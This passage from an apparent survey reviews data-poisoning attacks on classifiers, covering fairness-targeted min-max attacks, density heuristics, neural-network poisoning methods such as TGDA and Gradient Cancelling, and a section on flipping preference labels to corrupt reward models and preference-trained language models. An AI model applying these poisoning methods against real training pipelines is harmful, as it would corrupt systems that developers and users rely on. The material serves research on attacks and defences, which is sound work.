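### Adding disparity to the objective

Chang and colleagues extend the min–max method to victims that train under a fairness constraint. They replace the constraint with a penalty, so the objective becomes the training loss plus the equalised-odds gap on the training data, weighted by λ.

The gap depends on the poison as a whole, which makes it hard to score points one by one. Their solution is to ask what the gap would be if all εn poisoned points were copies of the candidate. In each round, the attacker picks the point from the pool with the highest value of

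ε × (its loss) + λ × (the gap with εn copies of it added).

Chang and colleagues' two algorithms choose points by the same rule but update the model differently. Algorithm 1 updates it to reduce both the loss and the weighted gap, so the model roughly approximates the fairness-constrained victim. Algorithm 2 reduces only the loss, so its model approximates an unconstrained victim. Chang and colleagues argue that Algorithm 2 is less likely to get stuck, whereas Algorithm 1 may settle on parameters far from the victim's or never settle.

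The two algorithms also use very different values of λ, the weight on the disparity term. Algorithm 2 uses λ = 100ε, so a rise of 0.01 in the gap counts as much as a rise of 1 in the loss. Algorithm 1 uses λ = ε on COMPAS and 0.1ε on Adult. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, it adds at most as much to a point's score as a loss of 1 on COMPAS or 0.1 on Adult. Comparing the two algorithms therefore also compares a strong disparity term with a weak one.

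The copying rule helps explain which points Algorithm 2 prefers. The COMPAS clean set has about 152 positive cases and 686 negative ones from the smaller racial group. Suppose that the model misclassifies 10 per cent of every subgroup. Adding 211 copies of a misclassified positive case from the smaller group raises the error rate in that subgroup to 62 per cent and the gap to 0.52. Adding as many copies of a misclassified negative case from the same group raises the error rate to 31 per cent and the gap to 0.21. At λ = 100ε, the difference between the two gaps counts as much as 31 units of loss, far more than the candidates' own losses are likely to differ by. If the gap is calculated from plain error counts, all misclassified points in a subgroup raise it equally, so the attack chooses between them by their loss. It would then mostly pick high-loss points from the smallest subgroup, and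 Chang and colleagues find that most of its poison does come from that subgroup.

With λ = 0, both algorithms reduce to the min–max method applied to a pool. In each round, the attacker picks the point with the highest current loss and then updates the model. Chang and colleagues use this version against unconstrained models and call it the optimal attack.

Algorithm 1 is optimal only in a narrow sense. Its poison is proven to come within the average regret of the best possible value of an approximate training objective, which includes the loss on the poison and uses the copying rule in place of the real gap. The derivation first replaces the clean loss with the larger loss on all the training data, then replaces the constrained problem with a penalised one whose value may be smaller. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the test loss, and the theorem gives no direct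 guarantee about test accuracy. It also doesn't cover Algorithm 2 with λ = 100ε, which the paper describes as its most effective attack.

### From a random draw to an optimised attack

The attacks that choose from a pool can be arranged as a ladder, in which each one adds something to the one before.

| Attack | How the attacker picks each point | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | At random from the pool | |
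| Hard example | At random from the points with high loss under a reference model | One trained model |
| Highest-loss example | In order of loss under a fixed model, starting with the highest | The most extreme points instead of a random draw |
| Highest-loss example with re-scoring | By highest loss under a model that is updated after every choice | A response to the poison chosen so far |
| Disparity term | By highest weighted sum of loss and gap, with re-scoring | Information about groups |

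Comparing neighbouring attacks in the table shows what each addition contributes. Chang and colleagues test every attack except the one that uses the highest-loss example without re-scoring. So if their λ = 0 attack does more damage than hard examples, it could be either because it picks more extreme points or because it re-scores them.

The published settings suggest that re-scoring may have contributed little. The step size was 0.001, and the attack takes one step per point, or 211 steps for 211 points. If all features lie between −1 and 1, no coefficient can move by more than about 0.23 in total under the λ = 0 update, so the ranking of the candidates might hardly change. The published procedure doesn't remove a chosen point from the pool. The attack may therefore inject many copies of a few points if repeats are allowed, or come close to taking the top 211 from a single ranking if they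 aren't.

The missing attack matters even more for adversarial labelling, where each point can have either label. The candidates with the highest loss are then mostly easy points with flipped labels. Picking them from a fixed ranking is therefore nearly the same as furthest-first flipping, except that the attacker adds the flipped points instead of changing labels in place. Furthest-first flipping did about as well as ALFA on linear SVMs, so it would be a much harder baseline to beat than random flips.

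## Accuracy loss in linear classifiers

Logistic regression and linear SVMs are quick to train, and researchers designed most of the attacks in the last section for them. In early experiments, optimising the features of poisoned points did far more damage than flipping labels at random. In a later study, a heuristic that needed little compute could match the optimised attacks, so the early results may be partly due to a weak baseline.

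### Early comparisons with random flips

Biggio and colleagues attacked linear SVMs trained on only 100 MNIST images each to tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). In three example runs, adding one optimised image (ε = 0.01) raised the test error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Each search started from a random image with a flipped label, which did much less damage on its own. During the search, the poisoned images came to look more like the digit named by their label. For example, the bottom of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1.

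Over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the number of poisoned images but varied a great deal, probably because the training and validation sets were so small.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also began with 100 training examples. On Spambase, their attack raised the error of logistic regression to about 30 per cent when poison made up 15 per cent of the training set. They compared the attack with random flips on MNIST, using 1,000 training images of all ten digits. Adding 60 optimised images nearly doubled the error of logistic regression, while the same number of random flips increased it much less.

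In a smaller test with three digits, ten optimised images among 1,000 raised the error from 2 to 4.3 per cent, while ten random flips raised it only to 2.1 per cent. The optimised attack clearly did better, but random flips at a budget of 0.01 are very easy to beat because the flipped images come from every class and their effects on the model largely cancel out.

### The density heuristic

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker needs a bilevel search (the hammer) to poison a linear classifier (the nut). Their attack, BetaPoisoning, adds training points where one class is densest and gives them the other class's label. Against a classifier that separates frogs from ships, it might try to make an image of a very typical frog and label it a ship.

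The attacker needs a set of validation images but not the victim's training data or model. If x₁ to xₙ are the validation images of the target class, the estimated density at a point x is

(1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h),

where h is the average distance between pairs of those images. The attack makes each poisoned image as follows:

1. Draw k images of the target class at random and give each a random coefficient between 0 and 1.
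2. Multiply the images by their coefficients and add them up, cutting off any pixel value outside the permitted range.
3. Change the coefficients by gradient ascent so that the density at the resulting image rises.
4. Stop when the density changes by less than 0.00001 from one step to the next.

This is still an optimisation, but it never retrains the victim and adjusts only k numbers. About 15 images were enough on MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, and 30 worked best on CIFAR-10, where each has 3,072 colour values.

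Cinà and colleagues used two pairs of digits, with 400 training images, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300. They attacked linear SVMs and logistic regression, each with strong regularisation (C = 1) and weak regularisation (C = 100). Regularisation penalises large coefficients, and a higher C gives training errors more weight relative to that penalty. Poison made up at most 20 per cent of the final training set, a budget of 0.25. They averaged the results over five runs.

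The paper plots accuracy but does not tabulate it. It describes the heuristic as about equal to the bilevel attacks on MNIST, and sometimes better when regularisation was weak, and reports consistent results on CIFAR-10. The heuristic also compared well with random label flips in a test with three digits at once, a setting the bilevel attack on SVMs was not designed for.

The difference in running time was much larger. The table gives the seconds needed to generate all the poison at the highest budget, which was 100 images for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10.

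| Victim and classes | Bilevel, C = 1 | Heuristic, C = 1 | Bilevel, C = 100 | Heuristic, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 4 or 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, 4 or 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| SVM, frog or ship | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, frog or ship | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |

In the most extreme case here, the bilevel attack took 4 hours and 41 minutes, while the heuristic took 9 seconds. Part of this gap is due to the solver used. On Spambase, Costa and colleagues optimised about 276 poisoned points with 57 free features each, from five starting positions, in 10 seconds.

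### Why the heuristic works

Cinà and colleagues give an example with two features and a single poisoned point. The validation loss is highest when the point lies far from the densest region, yet their heuristic attack targets that region and still does well. A true solution to the bilevel problem would cause a validation loss at least as high as the heuristic does. If the heuristic lowers test accuracy more, either the bilevel search stopped at a poor local maximum or a higher validation loss did not mean lower test accuracy.

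An invented example with one feature shows how the position of the poison points can affect accuracy loss. Two bell-shaped classes of 200 points each are centred at −2 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds 100 points, a budget of 0.25, and the victim uses logistic regression without regularisation.

| Added points | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Random flips, 50 from each class | 2.3% |
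| Random flips, all from the upper class | 13% |
| All at 2, with the lower class's label | 13% |
| All at 4, with the lower class's label | 30% |
| All at 6, with the lower class's label | 49% |

Poison at the densest point of the upper class does no more damage than random flips from that class. Its entire advantage over random flips from both classes comes from having all the wrong labels on one side, which moves the boundary into the upper class. Cinà and colleagues drew their random flips from the whole validation set. If their heuristic used one target class throughout an attack, it had the same advantage, and random flips from a single class would have been a fairer baseline.

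With thousands of features, density probably matters more than in this example. The squared distance between two random members of a class is on average twice the squared distance from a member to the class centre, so the estimated density tends to peak near an average image. Poisoned images close to that average resemble one another and shift the model in the same direction. Images with randomly flipped labels differ in many ways, and a linear model with 3,072 features and only 300 training images has enough parameters to fit many of them individually. But it cannot fit 75 near-copies of an average frog labelled "ship" without also moving the boundary for real frogs.

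The published settings suggest another possible explanation. Fifteen random coefficients between 0 and 1 add up to about 7.5, so the first candidate is far brighter than any real digit, even after the cut-off. The estimated density there may be so close to zero that the search stops almost immediately. If so, the poison would be effective because its pixel values are extreme, like the points at 4 and 6 in the table, and the attack would not really be a density heuristic.

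### The role of regularisation

Regularisation limits how far a single point can move the model. The coefficients of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of the training points, each with a weight of at most C. If the SVM separates the clean classes perfectly and the nearest clean points are at a distance of 1 from the boundary, the weights of all the clean points add up to 1. One poisoned point can then have as much weight as all of them had together if C = 1, and 100 times as much if C = 100, although the clean points also gain weight in response. This helps to explain how one image could do so much harm in the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, who used C = 1. It also fits the finding of Cinà and colleagues that victims were less robust at C = 100.

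Most attack experiments fix the regularisation strength in advance. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tested what happens if the victim adjusts this strength after the attack. They trained logistic regression on 5,000 images from pairs of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attacker replaced up to 35 per cent of the images. Without regularisation, or with a strength chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the test error rose sharply. Very strong regularisation limited the rise but made the model worse when there was no attack.

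The best results came from choosing the regularisation strength on a small trusted set of 500 or 1,000 clean images. The error rose only moderately under attack, and without poison the model was about as accurate as an unregularised one. The chosen strength increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. The attacker knew the trusted set and took the adjustment into account, so the improvement was not simply due to the attacker being unaware of the defence.

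Fixed regularisation can therefore exaggerate the damage from an optimised attack, and it can also distort comparisons between datasets. Costa and colleagues used the same penalty for every dataset but summed the loss over all training points, so the penalty had less effect on larger datasets. Relative to the average loss, it was about 20 times weaker on Spambase than on the smallest dataset. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy fell by 26 points on Spambase and by 1.5 points on the smallest dataset.

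### Why datasets differ

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared four optimised attacks at a budget of 0.03: gradient ascent, the min–max method and two attacks that aim for a bad model. The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets.

They explain the variation with three quantities, all measured along the direction of the clean model's coefficients. Separation is the distance between the average positive and the average negative example. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Region size is the distance between the two most extreme points the attacker may add. The table shows results for the best attack on a linear SVM. Enron is a collection of emails for spam filtering, and Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish.

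| Dataset | Clean error | Points added by attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

When classes are compact and far apart, few clean points lie near the boundary, so shifting it slightly causes few errors. A larger permitted region lets each poisoned point influence the classifier more. The clean error is a poor guide to either factor. After Suya and colleagues removed the 3 per cent of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2 per cent, but the attack still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points. Results for logistic regression were similar, with increases ranging from 1.8 points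 on 1s and 7s to 33.1 on Enron.

Their theory supports the role of region size with a version of the min–max upper bound:

test error ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(region size),

where ℓ(s) is the loss of a point on the wrong side of the boundary with a margin of −s. The bound is loose. For 1s and 7s, a tighter version allowed an error of up to 20.1 per cent, while the best attack reached 3.6. The dataset may be robust, or the attacks may be far from optimal. On Enron, several attacks did less damage as the budget grew, which under mild conditions an optimal attack would never do.

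Suya and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by letting the attacker of the classifier for 1s and 7s use pixel values up to 10 times the real maximum, without changing the clean data. The accuracy loss from the attack rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. In another test, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. This reduced the ratio of separation to spread from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the accuracy loss from 2.4 to 8.1 points, but it also changed the ratio of separation to region size.

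The Adult and Dogfish rows need some caution. The ratios are based only on test points that the clean model classifies correctly. With all test points included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although the attack added only 3.2 percentage points of error. On Dogfish, the attacker saw the test set and overfitted to it. At a budget of 0.03, the error was 31.8 per cent on the test set but only 6.5 per cent on the clean training data, so Suya and colleagues took both into account in their reported figure. A random baseline does not have this advantage because it never uses the test set.

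### When optimised features are worth the effort

A short calculation shows how region size and budget work together. Suppose two classes of equal size differ in one feature, and the attacker places half of the poison at each end of the permitted region with the wrong labels. If the feature's coefficient in logistic regression is zero, every prediction is 0.5 and every point has a gradient weight of 0.5. The clean points then pull the coefficient up with a total force of n × separation/4, and the poison pulls it down with εn × region size/4. The two are equal, and the model has learned nothing from the feature, when

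separation ÷ region size = ε.

At a budget of 0.03, Enron's ratio of 0.01 is well below this threshold, and every other ratio in the table is above it. The rule is only a rough guide for models with many features. When an outlier filter raised Enron's ratio to 0.11, the attack still added 25.6 points, probably because the classes overlap so much. The rule does explain why freedom to choose feature values helps an attacker more on some datasets than on others. An attacker limited to realistic points cannot exploit a large region, however well the attack selects them.

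Recent work leaves the comparison incomplete. Khan and Abusaqer tested random flips on images but no optimised attack, and Costa and colleagues tested an optimised attack on tabular data but no random flips. The optimised attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on a set of genuine and forged banknotes by 13 points at a budget of 0.05 and by 29 at 0.2. On breast-cancer biopsies, it reduced accuracy by only 1.4 and 9.9 points. The poison labels were split evenly between the classes, so the one-sided advantage in the invented example cannot explain these losses. With so few features, evenly split random flips would probably have done little, which suggests that most of the damage to the banknote classifier came from where the attack placed the points.

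An attacker may not need a bilevel search to find where to place the poisoned points. For a linear model whose features each have a fixed range, the permitted point with the highest loss is always a corner, where each feature takes its highest or lowest value depending on the sign of its coefficient and the label of the poisoned point. An attacker could train one model on clean data, find the highest-loss corner for each label and fill the poisoning budget with copies of those two points. In the two-feature example of Biggio and colleagues, gradient ascent against a linear SVM ended at a corner. None of these studies reports the corner attack as a baseline, so it is unclear how much a gradient search improves on it.

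## Accuracy loss in neural networks

Optimised poison reduced the accuracy of some linear classifiers by more than 25 percentage points at budgets of 0.05 or less. Neural networks are much harder to poison. Wrong labels barely affect them if the errors are spread out, and the optimised attacks that worked on linear models did little more damage than wrong labels until researchers designed attacks for networks.

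### Tolerance of wrong labels

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added mislabelled copies of training images at a budget of 0.03. On MNIST, with 42,000 clean training images, logistic regression lost 1.52 percentage points of accuracy. A network with three fully connected layers lost 0.05 points. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans an image with small learned filters, lost 0.01 points, or one extra error among 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, a deeper CNN called ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points.

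The rule for MNIST replaced each flipped label y with 10 − y, so the flips were not quite random. Every mislabelled 3, for example, became a 7. Taken literally, the rule leaves 5s unchanged and gives 0s a label that doesn't exist, which may have wasted up to a fifth of the poisoning budget. Changing a class's flipped labels to a single wrong class should normally do more harm than spreading them over all nine.

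Lu and colleagues also report losses of only 0.1 points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the CNN at a budget of 1, with as many flipped images as clean ones. The fixed rule is very unlikely to have produced this result. If every 3 and every 7 appeared once with each of the two labels, no network could learn which label was right. The wrong labels must have been more varied. If each image had one randomly mislabelled copy, the true label would make up half of the labels for images of each digit and each wrong label less than 6 per cent, so the true label would still be by far the most common.

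They see this result as supporting Rolnick and colleagues' 2017 finding that deep networks tolerate massive label noise. Evenly spread label flips also did fairly little harm in the 2026 test of text classifiers described earlier. But flips to easily confused topics did more harm, and Dahme's results with relabelled trucks suggest that networks are much less tolerant of errors concentrated in one small class.

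### Why older optimised attacks did little

Lu and colleagues also ran several older optimised attacks on the same MNIST victims. Back-gradient optimisation lowered the CNN's accuracy by 0.09 points, and an improved min–max attack lowered it by 0.06. They attribute these small drops to the attacks' running time and reliance on convex losses.

As described earlier, a weakness of the min–max objective is that it includes the loss on the poison. To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced only the objective in their own attack with the min–max one. The attack no longer worked. Logistic regression lost 0.02 points of accuracy, and the CNN gained 0.42. The improved min–max attack is meant to avoid this problem by aiming for a bad model, produced by training on data with many flipped labels. But a network trained on such data is still accurate, so it makes a poor target.

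Most older attacks also build their poison one point at a time. Against the CNN, back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, to make some 1,260 images. Earlier experiments used small training sets, which hid how slow the attacks were and made them look stronger. When Lu and colleagues attacked classifiers of 1s and 7s with the budget fixed at 0.03, the damage shrank as the training set grew.

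### Generating the poison with a network

Lu and colleagues train a second network to generate all the poison at once instead of building points one by one. This generator takes real training images with their labels and alters the images but not the labels. The attack, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between updating the generator and updating a copy of the victim. Each generator update accounts for how the victim would respond. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. A larger poisoning budget does not increase the running time.

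The table shows accuracy loss in percentage points at a budget of 0.03, with all poison added to the clean set. The last column gives the results of Gradient Cancelling, a later attack by the same researchers.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
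| MNIST, CNN | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | 4.29 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 5.54 | 13.73 |

On neural networks, TGDA clearly beat both label flips and back-gradient optimisation. On logistic regression, it beat back-gradient optimisation by only about a quarter of a point and tied with the improved min–max attack. The comparison with label flips is between attackers with different powers, because TGDA changes only the pixels and flipping changes only the labels.

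MetaPoison, an attack designed to make a network misclassify chosen images, was a stronger baseline on CIFAR-10. The researchers adapted it to reduce overall accuracy, and ResNet-18's fell by 2.05 points. TGDA reduced accuracy 2.7 times as much as MetaPoison and 35 times as much as label flips.

Most of TGDA's effect came from updating the copy of the victim during the attack. When the copy stayed fixed, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points of accuracy. Updating the copy once for each generator update raised the accuracy loss to 1.01 points, and updating it 20 times raised it to 1.50. By contrast, re-scoring candidates as the model changed may have contributed little to Chang and colleagues' attack on linear models.

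TGDA was still far from the strongest possible attack. Poison made for the CNN lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 for poison made for logistic regression itself. The generator evidently failed to find the most effective poison for the simplest of the three target models.

### Gradient Cancelling and the limits of pixel values

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu take their target models from parameter corruption, a method that changes a trained model's parameters directly to make it worse. They then use Gradient Cancelling to search for images that would lead training towards the corrupted model. On ResNet-18, this attack reduced accuracy by 13.73 percentage points at a poisoning budget of 0.03, about two and a half times as much as TGDA did.

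The paper has no label-flip baseline. It compares Gradient Cancelling with TGDA and with gradient matching, another adapted targeted attack. At this budget, gradient matching did more damage than TGDA on every model where the paper compares the two, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.01 points. TGDA was therefore not the strongest available baseline, although Gradient Cancelling did much more damage than either.

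They also prove that some bad models are out of reach at small budgets, even if the attacker may use any feature values at all. For binary logistic regression, let m be a point's margin under the target parameters. Multiplying the point's gradient by those parameters gives

−m/(1 + e^m).

Clean points that the target gets wrong have negative margins and contribute positive amounts. At the end of training the sum over all points must be zero, so the poison has to contribute a negative amount. But no point can contribute less than about −0.28, which it does at a margin of about 1.28, however extreme its features are. If the clean points contribute 0.14 on average, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 poisoned points for every clean one.

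For a network with ten classes, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the limit per poisoned point is about four times as large as with two classes. The target for ResNet-18 was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean model. The two-class formula, which the researchers found more predictive in practice, gives a budget of 1.29 for reaching the target, and the strict ten-class formula gives about a quarter of that. But a budget of 0.03 produced nearly two thirds of the accuracy loss, so an attack can do substantial harm without reaching its target.

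The threshold also falls when the target is less confident. Halving a linear classifier's parameters leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the classifier easier for an attack to reach. With targets scaled down in this way, the accuracy loss at a budget of 0.03 rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 12.03 points for the CNN.

In all these results, the poison could have pixel values outside the range of real images. When the researchers clipped the MNIST poison to the range of the clean data, the CNN's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points and the three-layer network's from 6.10 to 3.25. Logistic regression lost about 11 points instead of 23. The clipped attack was still stronger than TGDA, but clipping removed between 39 and 51 per cent of the original damage.

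### Metagradients on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues restricted their attack to valid pixel values from the start. They replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a budget of 0.025, and optimised both the images and their labels. A label could be split between classes, such as 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog". They used a separate set of 10,000 validation images to guide the search, and the attacker never saw the test set.

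Poisoning reduced accuracy on the test images from 92.4 to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The researchers measured this drop by training new networks from random parameters on reshuffled data, so it did not depend on the exact training run for which they had computed the poison.

The victim in this test used the researchers' own "metasmooth" training routine, the same one they had optimised the poison for. A real attacker can't choose the victim's routine, so the researchers also trained a standard version of the network with the same poison in its training set. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, about 70 per cent of the drop under the metasmooth routine.

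Engstrom and colleagues used Gradient Cancelling as their only comparison, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point with valid images. They attribute the difference from the 13.73 points reported earlier to the restriction on pixel values, but that may not be the whole explanation. Clipping removed at most about half of the accuracy loss on MNIST, whereas the loss here was more than 90 per cent smaller. The network, training routine and budget also differed between the two CIFAR-10 experiments.

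Replacing images instead of adding them probably made little difference. In a test on MNIST at a budget of 0.03, Gradient Cancelling lowered the CNN's accuracy by 9.55 points when the poison was added to the clean images and by 9.62 when it replaced some of them. The new attack's freedom to change labels could matter more, since Gradient Cancelling kept them fixed. It is unclear how much of the new attack's advantage came from this.

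Engstrom and colleagues report no random-flip baseline. It would probably have been very weak, because label flips at a slightly larger budget lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points. Even if random flips did ten times as much damage to this network, they would account for only 1.6 of the 14.4 points lost. An attack that optimises the labels but leaves the images unchanged would be a more useful baseline, but they don't report that either.

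### Damage per point of budget

Dividing the accuracy loss by the budget gives a rough way to compare attacks at different budgets. A value of 1 means that poisoning 1 per cent of the data lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and victim | Budget | Points lost | Points lost per 1% of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips, ResNet-18 | 3% added | 0.16 | 0.05 |
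| TGDA, ResNet-18 | 3% added | 5.54 | 1.8 |
| Gradient Cancelling, ResNet-18 | 3% added | 13.73 | 4.6 |
| Gradient Cancelling with valid images, metasmooth network | 2.5% replaced | Under 1 | Under 0.4 |
| Metagradient attack, metasmooth network | 2.5% replaced | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Metagradient attack, standard network | 2.5% replaced | 10.2 | 4.1 |

Engstrom and colleagues write that earlier attacks on large models struggled to exceed a value of 1. Their test of Gradient Cancelling fits this, but the published figures for ResNet-18 do not. Those are 1.8 for TGDA and 4.6 for Gradient Cancelling without the pixel restriction. Engstrom and colleagues' own result of 5.8 is close to the 5.2 that Costa and colleagues achieved against logistic regression on Spambase, so at least on CIFAR-10, a network can be about as vulnerable as a fairly fragile linear model.

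The scale is only useful for comparing attacks at similar budgets, because the first poisoned points do the most damage. TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 percentage points at a budget of 0.03, 6.28 at 0.1 and 17.21 at 1, so its value on the scale fell from 1.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.17. An attack tested only at a small budget will look more efficient than the same attack tested at a large one.

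### Flipped preferences in reward models

Label flips can also affect models that learn from human preferences. A reward model sees pairs of outcomes, such as two answers to the same question, together with a person's choice between them. It learns to give each outcome a score R, and developers often use these scores to train a language model. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers y to x is

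1/(1 + e^(−(R(y) − R(x)))).

This is the formula for logistic regression, with the difference between the two scores in place of β·x. A reward model is therefore a binary classifier of pairs, and an attacker can reverse a choice as easily as any other label.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, study an attacker who flips existing choices to promote or demote particular outcomes. For example, the attacker might want harmful answers to score higher than others. The success of this targeted attack depends on how often the target outcomes beat the alternatives. The attacker tries to avoid lowering the model's overall accuracy, because a drop would only help a defender notice the attack.

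They compare two ways of choosing the flips. The first treats the labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient of the attacker's objective and converts the result back into flips. The second flips the pairs whose outcomes are closest to the target, measured for instance by distance between feature vectors or difference in reward. The tests covered simulated robot control, Atari games, product recommendations and the safety of a language model's answers.

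The simple rankings often matched the gradient method and sometimes clearly beat it, though the best choice varied between tasks. In many cases, the best attack succeeded nearly every time by flipping 1 to 10 per cent of the labels, and 0.3 per cent was enough on the language-model task.

Such a small budget can work because the attacker concentrates the flips on relevant pairs. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of all pairs involve outcomes similar to the target. An attacker who flips 0.3 per cent of all labels can reverse three quarters of the labels on these pairs, whereas the same number of random flips would reverse about 0.3 per cent of them. Random flipping is therefore an extremely weak baseline, which almost any ranking that finds relevant pairs should beat. Comparing against distance ranking is a much better test of whether gradients help.

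The best ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison* (2023), makes a reward model favour longer answers. The attacker keeps the pairs whose flipped labels would reward length, discards those for which a flip would change the clean model's loss too much, then flips the remaining pairs whose two answers differ most. The change in loss is |R(y) − R(x)|, the size of the pair's margin, so RankPoison excludes the large-margin pairs that furthest-first flipping would select.

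More recently, researchers have looked for better ways to choose the flips. *SAFER* (2025) selects pairs using interpretable features from inside the reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) attacks direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It assumes a log-linear model, in which each flip has a simple effect.

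Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and let p be the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Up to a constant factor, the pair contributes −(1 − p)v to the gradient before its label is flipped and pv afterwards. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by exactly v, whatever the model's current parameters. To reach a chosen bad model, the attacker needs a small set of pairs whose vectors v add up to the required shift.

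This is the same idea as Gradient Cancelling, except that the attacker can only include or exclude whole pairs. Yang and colleagues give two search methods, one based on lattices and one that picks pairs greedily. They also derive conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target.

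## Accuracy and group disparity in one experiment on COMPAS and Adult

Most of the experiments so far compare an optimised attack with a single baseline or none, and few measure disparity. Chang and colleagues tested all three baselines and several optimised attacks, and measured accuracy and the equalised-odds gap. On COMPAS, the optimised attacks did far more damage than the baselines. On Adult, random label flipping lowered accuracy more than any attack that could only choose real points, which contradicts a claim in the paper.

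### The set-up

The protected attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in Adult. Both are also features, so a model can treat the two groups differently. Chang and colleagues moved the hardest points into the attack pool, so the clean and test sets contain none of them. They did this because models trained on the full datasets did little better than a constant classifier, which made the effect of poison hard to see.

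| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training points | 2,111 | 15,385 |
| Test points | 528 | 6,594 |
| Points in the attack pool | 2,639 | 26,863 |
| Hard examples in the pool | 2,112 (80%) | about 4,880 (18%) |
| Points added at ε = 0.1 | 211 | 1,538 |
| Runs | 100 | 50 |

The attacks targeted four versions of logistic regression. One was unconstrained, two used the reductions method with δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and one used post-processing to reach exact equality on the training data (δ = 0).

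The optimised attacks were the min–max attack without a disparity term (λ = 0, "loss only" below) and the two algorithms that include the term. Each had a sampling version, which used only real points, and a labelling version, which could also flip labels. The attacker knew the clean data, the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues tried three weights for the disparity term in each algorithm and reported results for one, while each baseline had only one version.

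### Results on COMPAS

The table shows average test accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.1, with the equalised-odds gap on the test data in brackets.

| Attack | Unconstrained | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 (0.21) | 94.0 (0.11) | 93.5 (0.06) | 87.4 (0.07) |
| Random sampling | 94.3 (0.19) | 92.1 (0.08) | 89.2 (0.11) | 84.3 (0.13) |
| Hard examples | 94.2 (0.19) | 91.5 (0.09) | 88.2 (0.13) | 83.7 (0.15) |
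| Random label flipping | 94.0 (0.23) | 92.8 (0.09) | 90.8 (0.07) | 84.4 (0.10) |
| Sampling, loss only | 87.6 (0.26) | 81.5 (0.19) | 78.0 (0.30) | 70.8 (0.27) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 2 | – | 80.6 (0.29) | 73.1 (0.37) | 71.6 (0.53) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 1 | – | 81.2 (0.12) | 77.6 (0.21) | 73.9 (0.25) |
| Labelling, loss only | 84.8 (0.28) | 76.3 (0.13) | 73.3 (0.19) | 68.3 (0.25) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 2 | – | 77.6 (0.28) | 71.0 (0.39) | 70.1 (0.55) |
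| Labelling, Algorithm 1 | – | 80.1 (0.11) | 76.6 (0.12) | 70.5 (0.13) |

All three baselines leave the unconstrained model's accuracy at about 94 per cent. The loss-only attack lowers it to 87.6 per cent by choosing real points, and to 84.8 per cent if the attack can also flip labels. Accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of less than two points across runs, so a difference of more than six points between averages of 100 runs isn't due to chance.

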